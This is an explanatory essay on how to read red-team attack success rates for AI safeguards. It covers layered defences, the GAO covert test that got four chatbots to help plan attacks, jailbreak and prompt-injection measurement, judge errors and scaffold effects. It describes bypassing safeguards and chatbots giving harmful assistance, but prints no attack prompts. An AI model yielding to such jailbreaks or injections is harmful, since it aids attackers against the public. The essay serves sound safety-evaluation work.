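# What a red-team success rate shows about deployed AI safeguards

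## Safeguards, red teaming and the setup under test

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop people from misusing an AI system. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs or outputs, and banning accounts. Developers and outside testers check how well safeguards work by red teaming, which means deliberately attacking the system, roughly as a hostile user would, and recording what gets through. They often summarize the results as an attack success rate, the percentage of harmful goals that the attacks achieved under a stated counting rule. A judge, which can be a person or a program, decides whether each attack succeeded.

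Suppose testers report that they got past the safeguards 47% of the time, and the developer replies that the testers used the wrong setup. Quite possibly both are right and are describing different systems, but it may also be that the figure is worthless or that the reply is an excuse.

The 47% is hypothetical, but a real test in 2026 led to a similar dispute. That spring, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency's investigators triggered safeguards on all four, got around them with common techniques, and obtained usable attack-planning information from each in under 12 hours. When the findings came out in November, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the testing "took place months ago on an older version of ChatGPT", according to Tom's Guide's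 *US senator readies AI safety hearings*. Google also pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, as IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reported. OpenAI then took the requests behind 325 of the responses and replayed them on its newer GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often or gave safer alternatives. GAO did not independently verify this result. Its investigators had worked out those requests against the older model, so the replay shows little about what they would get from the newer one if they started again.

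News reports can give attack success rates without enough detail to interpret them. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* relayed figures from a tracker run by the security company Gray Swan, with attack success rates from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* adds that the attacks were indirect prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that the model reads) and that 94.3% was the probability of compromise across 15 attacks. That could mean the average success rate over the 15 attacks or the chance that at least one of them works, and the two can differ greatly.

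### One request, several layers

The safeguards an attacker has to get past vary by product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model that newer ones have since replaced, gives enough detail to follow a request, such as one for help breaking into a company's network, through a real system.

The model reads the user's request after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the product, which the user normally never sees. OpenAI uses the system prompt for, among other things, its policy on when the model must ask for confirmation before it acts on someone's computer. Developers who use the model through the API, the interface for building it into other software, can customize that policy, so the system prompt may differ from one customer to the next.

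As a further safeguard, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 itself to refuse requests that clearly enable harm, such as deploying malware or stealing credentials. A refusal would normally leave the user without the requested help.

If the model does start to help, the next safeguard is a filter, a separate program that can check the user's input, the model's output or both. OpenAI's monitor for cyber misuse has two tiers. A fast classifier checks only whether the content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a second model, which reasons about safety, classifies the response using a taxonomy of cyber threats and blocks it if its category is high risk.

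Some systems can also reroute a suspicious request to a different model, perhaps an older or less capable one. The user still gets an answer, but from a model they did not choose. Testers may therefore believe they are measuring one model when some of their hardest prompts have gone to another.

Account enforcement is the slowest layer. When an account crosses OpenAI's thresholds for cyber risk, the company may send it to automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban, and include a stricter blocking mode, a suggestion to apply for vetted access, and suspension. Enforcement responds to a pattern of behaviour over time, so a test that sends single prompts from a protected research account will barely exercise it. Enforcement can also come too late. IBTimes UK reported that one of the companies in GAO's tests suspended an investigator's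 account only after the testing had ended, and that two others removed parts of the chat histories, though the auditors could not determine whether a safeguard or an error was responsible.

With this many layers, a claim that an attack got through is unclear unless it specifies which layers the attack passed. When expert red-teamers attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards against biological misuse, sustained effort produced failures in the model itself, but OpenAI reports that its safety classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks among them (jailbreaks are prompts or techniques that get a model to break its safety policy). Counting the model's failures would have given a different success rate for the same attacks than counting the harmful answers that reached a user.

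In the same card, OpenAI estimates that about 0.056% of conversation turns with GPT-5.5 in ordinary traffic would potentially violate its harassment policy, counting only the model's behaviour. It expects the rate in production to be lower because other layers would catch some of these turns. That is reasonable, but the 0.056% does not measure the other layers. How much other layers can reduce the rate varies. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that the average attack success rate fell from 73.2% with no defences to 8.7% with the full set.

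*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses "large language model system" to mean the whole deployed system, including models, prompts, safety policies, memory, tools, monitoring and human operators. It also pairs types of attacker with the defences relevant to each. For an attacker who can only type prompts and read answers, it lists refusal training, output filters, rate limits and abuse monitoring. For one who plants text in a web page that the system will later retrieve, different defences matter, such as labels that record where a text came from and tight limits on what the model may do with it. A test therefore needs a threat model, which states who is attacking and with what goals, access, skill and budget. Without one, nobody can tell which defences the attacks tested.

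### What a red team is for

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), Microsoft's AI red team describes its work in terms of the system under attack, the actor the testers imitate, and the tactics they use. The system is the end-to-end model or application. The actor can be an adversary or an ordinary user who causes a failure by accident.

A typical red team searches for breaks. Its members try an attack, look at the response, adjust their approach and try again, focusing on where the system looks weak. Gray Swan ran an agent red-teaming challenge with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body. When it published the results, the company said that the goal was to find breaks, and it offered the attack success rates as a secondary picture of relative robustness. The leaderboard ranked people by the number of unique breaks and then by speed, and the top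 five had 924 each. Participants in such a contest have no reason to spread their attempts evenly over the possible attacks, or over the kinds of harm that matter most, so the success rates depend partly on where they chose to look.

A fixed benchmark gives every model the same requests, so the scores can be compared and others can repeat the test. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse when common adversarial techniques are used. It also scores models on harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first. But an attacker who is refused will rephrase the request, and a benchmark that moves on to the next item can't measure what the rephrased request would have achieved.

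Some tests sit in between. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. It was looking for universal jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and about $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, while FAR.AI found none with the same search on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A price is arguably more useful to a defender than a percentage, but it still applies only to one set of techniques tried on one setup.

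### Tested, recommended and deployed

The configuration of a system under test is everything about it that can change the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the response of a system L to a prompt P as L(P; φ), where φ stands for settings such as the system prompt, the maximum answer length and the temperature (how much randomness goes into the choice of words). The answer to the same prompt may change when φ changes. For a commercial product, φ must also include the model version, the filters and their thresholds, the tools the model can use, the customer's access tier and the enforcement behind it. Attackers can sometimes change φ too. Chouldechova and colleagues count altering the system prompt as one way to jailbreak a model, and whether a real attacker could do that depends on which version of the product the attacker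 can reach.

The tested configuration is the one the testers attacked. Artificial Analysis, for example, reports that it tested proprietary models through the developers' own endpoints and ran open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) locally, without safety classifiers. The recommended configuration is the one the developer advises. A company that publishes a model's weights might tell its customers to run a particular filter alongside the model, but some will leave it out because it slows the system down.

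The deployed configuration is the one users reach, which for most of the public is the default and often free version. SOFX's *Eight of Ten AI Chatbots Assisted Teen Users Planning Violent Attacks* (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested the default free versions of ten chatbots in late 2025 while posing as teenagers planning violent attacks. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the most extreme results came from Perplexity, which assisted in 100% of responses, and Meta AI, which assisted in 97%. GAO's investigators also used the publicly available versions. They worked without the developers' knowledge, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, so no company could have prepared a special version for them.

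A model's default settings matter when interpreting a red-team success rate. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* reports that the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage points lower with reasoning mode on than with it off. Reasoning is off by default, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026).

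"Deployed" may also refer to several configurations at once. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, where it controls the whole product, and through the API, where developers could adjust some of the instructions. Vetted customers in a program called Trusted Access for Cyber could get help with advanced security work that the monitor blocks for everyone else. A company that builds its own product on the API may add tools, a long system prompt and its own filters, creating a configuration that OpenAI may never have tested. A success rate measured on one of these configurations applies primarily to that configuration.

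The developer's complaint about the 47% could mean several things, some more serious than others. If the testers switched off a filter that every user faces, the 47% describes only part of the system, and the rate for the whole system is unknown, though probably lower. If they left out a filter that the developer only recommends, the figure may be about right for every customer who ignored the recommendation. If they attacked last spring's model through the public app, the 47% described the deployed system at the time, and a new test is needed to find the current rate.

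### Description, inference, verdict

Even when the configuration is settled, people use a success rate to make claims of very different strength. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds, using a made-up comparison in which one jailbreaking method scores 0.65 and another 0.40. Saying that the first score is higher is a descriptive statement about particular attacks, settings and judgments. Saying that the first method would also do better on untried cases is an inference. Saying that it is the superior method is an evaluation, which depends on what "superior" ought to mean.

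For the hypothetical test, the description would be that these attacks achieved 47 of 100 goals on this configuration and this date, according to this judge. Good records are enough to support that description, and the developer's complaint does not undermine it.

"Attackers achieve about 47% of their goals against this system" is an inference from the measured rate to a quantity that nobody observes directly, called the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues define the estimand as the probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model, which consists of a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The inference requires that the 100 goals represent the requests of interest, that the testers resemble the attackers of interest, and that the judge apply the criterion reasonably well. A confidence interval accounts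 only for random sampling error, so it can't correct for a test that measures the wrong quantity. Similarly, if a clinical trial compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, enrolling more patients would not fix the comparison.

Judging whether a system is safe enough requires all of that plus a standard. Somebody has to decide how bad each success would be, how many are tolerable, and whether the success criterion has anything to do with harm. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as undesirable whenever it contains the word "hibiscus", which one could measure with perfect accuracy without learning anything about safety.

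OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5 contains all three kinds of claim. It describes a universal jailbreak that UK AISI found after six hours of expert work, which worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated the safeguards and reports that the final launch configuration blocked all the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks from its external campaigns. This is also a description, since it covers only attacks already on record, but it is easy to mistake for an inference about attacks in general. UK AISI might have supplied some evidence for that inference, but a configuration problem in the version it received prevented it from verifying the final setup. The verdict, from OpenAI's internal safety advisory group, is that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". That may well have been correct, but the published test results do not establish it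 without a standard for "sufficiently" and some reason to think that another six hours of expert work would have been less successful.

GAO's investigators got past the safeguards of four public AI products. According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*, Anthropic objected that the tests captured a point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not support comparisons between platforms, and GAO agreed. These limits do not weaken the finding that investigators got past the safeguards. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the work, said that a terrorist could log on and walk away with "a concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. That is an inference from what GAO's investigators did to what someone else could do, and it calls for care because, by MeriTalk's account, the investigators assembled the plans partly from outside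 sources and their own experience.

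## What the percentage measures

Anyone who generalizes from 47 successes in 100 goals beyond the test itself has to say which quantity the figure estimates. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft argue that many published comparisons are between success rates that measure different quantities.

### The quantity behind the rate

The quantity being estimated depends on all three parts of the threat model: the success criterion, the distribution of harmful requests and the attacker's conditions. The success criterion, s, is 1 for a response that counts as undesirable behaviour and 0 for any other. The attacker's conditions cover what they know, what they can change, how many attempts they have, and whether they can practise on the target or only on another model.

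Testers can't use any of the three parts directly. They use a judge in place of s, a list of requests (often only a hundred or so) in place of the distribution, and one particular protocol in place of the conditions. A judge that differs from s introduces measurement error. If s is a bad definition of harm, even a perfect judge won't fix the problem, which Chouldechova and colleagues call a conceptual gap and treat as separate from measurement error.

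The value of s depends on what counts as a success, which can be hard to decide. Suppose a model answers a request for a harmful procedure but leaves out half the steps. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six automated judges that recur in jailbreak research, and their rules treat such a case differently. JailbreakRadar can count an incomplete or fictionalized answer as a success if it makes useful progress toward the request. JailMeter requires a sufficiently complete answer, while StrongReject scores how convincing and specific the answer is. All of these rules are defensible, but rates computed under different rules estimate different probabilities.

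The percentage also depends on which goals the red team chose. Recent guidance on AI benchmarks from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As ExecutiveGov summarizes it, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is an estimate of performance across a broader population of similar questions. A red team's 47% could be exactly right for its own 100 requests but a poor guide to the requests that attackers would make. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, test conditions such as the make-up of the red team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can also significantly change the outcome.

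Chouldechova and colleagues give two requirements that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of two rates. Conceptual coherence requires that if we knew the estimands (the probabilities the rates are meant to measure) exactly, the difference between them would be sound evidence for the claim, for instance that one system is safer than another. Measurement validity requires each rate to measure its own estimand accurately.

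Running the same procedure on two systems does not guarantee a valid comparison. If a developer has trained its new model on the test questions, the test measures something different on that model than on the old one. A comparison can also be valid when the procedures differ. Comparing toxic speech in English and French, for example, requires one definition of toxic speech but a different test for each language.

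In an earlier workshop paper, *AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory*, Chouldechova and colleagues (2024) argued that people generally should not compare success rates across time, settings or systems. Their later version, published in the position paper track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, instead sets out when such comparisons work. A textbook chapter, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, already teaches the two requirements.

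These requirements do not apply to all red teaming, as Chouldechova and colleagues say. Much of it is a search for examples of undesirable behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought to look for. An example proves that the behaviour can occur, even without a meaningful percentage. GAO's test of four chatbots was mostly a search of this kind. The requirements matter once someone treats a percentage as a measurement and compares it with another.

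### One attempt or many

An attack success rate is usually the share of goals achieved, not the share of attacks that worked, as the name suggests. Testers therefore have to decide when a goal counts as achieved. For a one-shot rate, they make one attempt at each goal. For an any-of-K rate, they make K attempts at each goal and count it as achieved if at least one works.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, derive the relation between the two for a single goal. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K. In every other case at least one succeeds, which gives

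any-of-K probability = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, this comes to about 10% for 10 attempts, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392.

The number 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined. Huang and colleagues had compared their own jailbreaking method, Generation Exploitation, with an established one called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

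The two figures were counted differently. For GCG, Huang and colleagues spent 500 steps refining an attack on each request, then generated and judged one response to the final version. For Generation Exploitation, they sampled eight responses under each of 49 sampling settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge ruled only on that one. Chouldechova and colleagues found in their own runs that picking the response with a scoring model instead of the judge lowered the rate only modestly. If each response to a request had a one in a hundred chance of success, the request would therefore nearly always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and a failure for GCG.

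Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but its success rate of 0.89 against GCG's 0.31 can't establish that. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test that also gives GCG 392 attempts, drawn from the 500 versions of the attack it produces as it runs.

Gray Swan's 94.3% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL could be either an average success rate across attacks or the rate at which at least one of 15 attacks worked. By the same arithmetic, the second reading would require each attack to work only about 17% of the time, if the attacks were independent.

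Testers also differ in whether they let the attack vary from goal to goal. Suppose a team has ten attack templates, each of which achieves a different ten of 100 goals. The success rate is 100% if a goal counts as achieved when any template works, and 10% if the team reports only its best template. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone worried about universal jailbreaks. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers have used the label "Top-1" for both calculations and that published code often omits the calculation.

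### Why the average over goals matters

A test has many goals, and some are much easier to achieve than others. If p_i is the one-shot probability for goal i, the any-of-K rate for the whole test is

any-of-K rate = average over all goals of 1 − (1 − p_i)^K.

Putting the test's overall one-shot rate into the single-goal formula gives the right answer only if every goal has the same p.

Two systems can have the same one-shot rate of 20% but differ under repeated attempts. Against system A, each attempt has a 20% chance of success, whatever the goal. Against system B, attempts always succeed for 20 of 100 goals and never succeed for the other 80. With ten independent attempts per goal, the expected success rate rises to 89% against A but stays at 20% against B. For a given one-shot rate and independent attempts, the any-of-K rate (the share of goals achieved at least once in K attempts) is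 highest when all goals are equally vulnerable, as they are for A. Putting the overall one-shot rate p into the single-goal formula, 1 − (1 − p)^K, therefore gives an upper limit on the any-of-K rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar effect when they reran part of Huang and colleagues' experiment. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat the same 100 harmful requests and sampled 49 responses to each request under each of the 49 settings, and also at higher temperatures than the original study used. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which adds up quickly over 49 attempts. Most of the effect came from combining very random settings with counting the best of many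 attempts, whereas Huang and colleagues had concluded that certain settings make a model more vulnerable.

The ranking of two attacks can even reverse as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM and a method that makes small random changes to the text of a request. ADV-LLM succeeded more often with one attempt per goal, but the random changes did better with 15.

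How fast a rate climbs depends largely on the goals with very small p. Schaeffer and colleagues analysed repeated attacks on several models with 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. For each individual request, the chance that every attempt would fail shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most of the models, the average of that chance over all requests shrank far more slowly, because the easy requests succeeded early and the rest had tiny success probabilities. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every request succeeded against it within the permitted number of attempts, which left no very hard requests to slow the average down.

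Feng and colleagues use this to forecast the success rate at larger K. They model the spread of p across goals with a Beta distribution, a flexible two-parameter curve between 0 and 1. When K is large, the share of goals not yet achieved is then roughly proportional to K^(−a), where the parameter a governs how many goals have p near zero. If a were 0.3, ten times as many attempts would halve that share, so a test that reached 60% after 100 attempts per goal should reach about 80% after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per goal, they predicted the rate at 1,000 with a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a baseline method.

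Feng and colleagues point out that such a forecast holds only for the combination of requests, attack, model and judge that produced the data. The forecast also relies on the assumed curve where the data are thinnest. After 100 attempts, a goal with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success per attempt usually looks the same as a goal that can't be achieved.

Repetition is so effective that it makes a demanding baseline for any attack claimed to be better. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreaking methods on eight models, counting a goal as achieved if any of about 50 attempts worked. They also measured how often the plain requests succeeded without a jailbreak, but allowed only one attempt at each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in their study, the plain requests succeeded at a rate of 0.31.

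Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 plain requests from the same model, but at a temperature of 2.0. The success rate was 0.83. In the original study, the best jailbreak had reached 0.88 on this model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The comparison is not exact because Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, although they expected the two judges to agree on most responses. An ordinary chat app also wouldn't let users choose such a high temperature.

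Llama 2 is an old model, and these numbers don't show how a current one would perform. But the point about counting attempts applies to any system whose answers vary between attempts. If one attack gets 50 attempts and the baseline gets one, some or even most of the difference in their success rates may come from the extra attempts.

### Test requests that break no policy

A high success rate may also mean that the requests were harmless. Chu and colleagues wrote ten requests for each of 16 categories drawn from the usage policies of major providers such as OpenAI and Google. The plain requests had success rates between 0.31 and 0.52 depending on the model, and the rates reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories, including Adult Content. Rates this high for plain requests mean either that the models were very unsafe or that something was wrong with the test.

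Chouldechova and colleagues found that one request in the Adult Content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps and another asked how the subscription model of adult websites works. It's hard to see how answering either would violate any provider's policy.

Chu and colleagues had reported success rates above 0.80 on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category, "despite OpenAI's explicit prohibition". Chouldechova and colleagues checked the category's ten requests against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. Several asked only whether the model could do something, such as generate campaign materials, and didn't name a campaign. A model can answer yes to that question without producing any campaign materials.

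Chu and colleagues published sample answers from Llama 3 to ten requests in this category. Llama 3 refused the one request that clearly called for a refusal and responded to the other nine, but three of those responses asked for more information instead of providing campaign material. A test that counted every response other than a refusal as a success would have given Llama 3 a rate of 90% in this category.

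Flawed test requests can shift a rate considerably. If 20 of the 100 requests in the hypothetical test were harmless and the system rightly answered all of them, the attackers achieved 27 of 80 harmful goals, a rate of 34% rather than 47%.

Even when every request is harmful, comparisons between categories are risky. Attacks might succeed on 60% of requests about crime and 30% of requests about hate speech because the crime requests were easier to get past the safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a novice test in one subject and a graduate-level test in another. They note that current practice offers no principled way to match the difficulty. The comparison would be reasonable if both lists reflected the harmful requests that real users send. It would then show which kind of misbehaviour is more common in use, though not which safeguard is weaker in absolute terms.

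### When the judge is wrong

Suppose that the requests are sound and the counting rules match. The judge can still miss real successes or count failures as successes. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognizes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If α is the true probability of success on a single attempt, real successes add TPR × α to the reported rate, and failures add FPR × (1 − α). On average, then,

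expected rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which one of two equally safe systems looks 14 points worse. Both have a true attack success rate of 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46. These numbers imply that the judge has a true positive rate of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second. On the first system, 0.45 of the measured rate comes from real successes and 0.15 from failures that the judge counts as successes, compared with 0.38 and 0.08 on the second.

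Real judges do treat models differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite work by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who noticed that their two judges often marked a particular type of safe response from Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake that was rare on other models. In the same work, a rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so which model appeared more vulnerable depended on the judge.

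A judge's accuracy depends a good deal on the responses it has to judge. Mu ran six judges on 400 responses that human annotators had already labelled. The best, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false positive rate of 5.8%. A classifier from the HarmBench project agreed 88.3% of the time. Mu also used a harder set of 330 responses with no outright refusals. Humans had labelled 73 of these responses as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge was 85.5% accurate on this set, but only 64.7% of the responses it marked as successful had also been labelled successful by humans.

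Mu's figures imply that this judge marked about 85 responses as successes, roughly 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. The reported rate would have been 26% and the true rate 22%. The errors partly cancel, so the rate is more accurate than the judge's individual verdicts, but there's no reason to expect them to cancel equally well on another model. The human labels are imperfect too, and each dataset came from a team that had proposed one of the six judges. However, JADES did best on both datasets, and its developers had built only one of them.

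*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower accuracy for automated judges. A group from Munich and Montreal attacked four open-weight models, used a version of StrongReject to flag seemingly harmful responses, and had people label 6,642 of these. The labellers found 1,437 harmful, or 22% (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). The group then tested four other judges on a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many did little better. The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set, was right on 45% of the responses that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests, and on 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model.

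These results are less contradictory than they look. Labellers in *A Coin Flip for Safety* saw only responses that one judge, StrongReject, had flagged. This excluded the obvious refusals, which almost any judge gets right, and the only harmless responses left were ones StrongReject had got wrong. "Close to a coin flip" therefore describes judges' accuracy on hard cases, and their accuracy over all the responses in a test would be higher. But a reported success rate counts only flagged responses as successes, so the hard cases strongly affect it.

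The judge's false alarms matter even more under any-of-K counting, because the chance of at least one grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a real success does. If a system never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, and those mistakes are independent, a test with 392 attempts per goal will report a success rate of 98%. Real mistakes cluster on particular requests, so the figure would be lower in practice, but the effect can still be large. One attack in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which samples up to 10,000 responses per request, had the highest success rate in the paper's main illustration before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. Feng and colleagues' forecasts have the same weakness, because they count whatever the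 judge flags as a success and so project its false alarms along with the real successes.

If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct a one-shot rate by solving the formula for α:

α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists have used it to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that act as judges. To estimate the two error rates, the testers have people label a sample of responses, called a calibration set. In the example with the two equally safe systems, the correction gives the same result for both, as it should: (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5.

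This works only because the calculation uses each system's own error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one calibration set for several models can bias the comparison between them. If the testers had calibrated the judge on the first system and applied the result to both, the corrected rates would have been 0.50 and 0.27, and the false gap would have grown from 14 points to 23. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore recommend checking the judge separately on each system and each attack method, which they say studies rarely do.

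The correction also becomes unreliable when TPR and FPR are close, because the formula divides by their difference, which magnifies calibration errors. If a judge does no better than chance, the two rates are equal and the formula has no solution, so people have to read the responses themselves.

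## How the setup changes the rate

Two teams can use the same requests, counting rule and judge and still report different success rates if they attack different configurations. Testers can measure one component's effect by sending the same attacks twice and changing only that component in between. Few published tests do this. Developers mostly compare one whole model with another, and security vendors often change several things at once, so it's safer to treat their figures as suggestions of what to investigate than as estimates of one component's effect.

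### The model and its settings

A developer can replace a product's checkpoint, the saved version of the model that answers requests, without changing the product's name. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns that its results for older models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch.

Newer checkpoints usually resist attacks better, but not on every test. The same card scores four models on prompt injections planted in the output of connected tools. Expressed as attack success rates, the scores are 35.1% for GPT-5.1, 2.9% for GPT-5.2, 0.2% for GPT-5.4 and 3.7% for GPT-5.5, so the newest model did worse than the one before it. On cyber requests, the share of responses that broke OpenAI's policy doubled from 3.6% for GPT-5.4 to 7.2% for GPT-5.5 with prompts from real traffic, but fell slightly, from 2.7% to 2.5%, with synthetic prompts.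 OpenAI picked challenging cases for both sets, so neither percentage estimates how often GPT-5.5 breaks the policy in ordinary use.

Comparisons between models can also favor the newer one, because developers often build their tests from prompts that beat older models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusal rates on a fixed set of jailbreaks that attacker models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how the jailbreaks were made. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. That helps test whether Astra's training generalizes, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

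The system prompt can raise or lower the success rate. An operator might lower it by telling the model to refuse anything about weapons, or raise it by telling the model that all its users are security professionals. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites earlier work in which system prompts shaped the behaviour of AI agents as much as the underlying model did. It also cites IatroBench, in which five models all gave less information about the same clinical case when the person asking seemed to be a patient rather than a physician. A system prompt that describes the users could plausibly have a similar effect.

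Sampling settings matter mostly when attackers get several attempts, as Chouldechova and colleagues showed by varying the temperature on Llama 2. The effect of letting a model reason before it answers is less clear. Cisco found that Grok 4.1 Fast was far harder to attack with reasoning on, but Gringras cites a study of 13 models in which longer reasoning made them less safe.

A limit on output length can cut off a harmful answer before it becomes useful, while a long answer has more chances to meet a grader's criteria. OpenAI corrects for this in HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, by deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5.5 by 64.2 points to 58.4 before the correction but trails by 50.9 to 56.5 after it, because its answers were nearly twice as long. HealthBench doesn't involve attacks, but a judge who scores harmful details against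 a rubric could easily favour long answers in the same way.

The computing budget also matters for agents, which work through a task in many steps. UK AISI reports that standard evaluations cap the computing power an agent can use, and that raising the cap changes how capable the agent appears. If an agent agrees to a harmful task but runs out of budget halfway, a test may record a failed attack even though no safeguard stopped the agent.

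Settings can also be wrong. Nearly three weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI revised the model's HealthBench results because the original evaluations were misconfigured.

### Scaffolds and tools

Many products put the model inside a scaffold, software that splits up the work, calls the model several times and passes the results along. Gringras ran one of the few independent studies that keep the models the same and change the scaffold. It tested six models, as available in February 2026, both directly and inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 responses. Gringras registered the main study's plan before running it, which made it harder to pick a convenient analysis afterwards. The benchmarks measured bias, truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). None measured attack success, so the study shows how much a safety score can depend on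 the setup, but not how much easier a jailbreak becomes.

Two of the scaffolds each lowered the safety score by an average of 0.8 percentage points, within the two-point margin that Gringras had decided in advance to count as equivalent. The third, called map-reduce, cuts a task into pieces, gives the pieces to separate copies of the model and combines their answers. It lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one more unsafe response in every 14.

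The map-reduce result seems to come largely from a side effect of cutting up the questions. Most were multiple choice, and the cutting step usually dropped the answer options. The copies of the model therefore answered open-ended questions, and the final step had to turn their answers back into a choice. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that switching otherwise identical questions between multiple-choice and open-ended form changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. Those changes partly reflect how the answers were scored, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a model judged the open-ended ones. Mu likewise found that the choice of judge can change the conclusions of a jailbreak study.

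The effect varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the same sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Evaluators therefore cannot estimate the effect of a scaffold by subtracting a fixed amount from the bare model's score. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. The study needs replication, partly because Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. The map-reduce result did hold up when that model was excluded.

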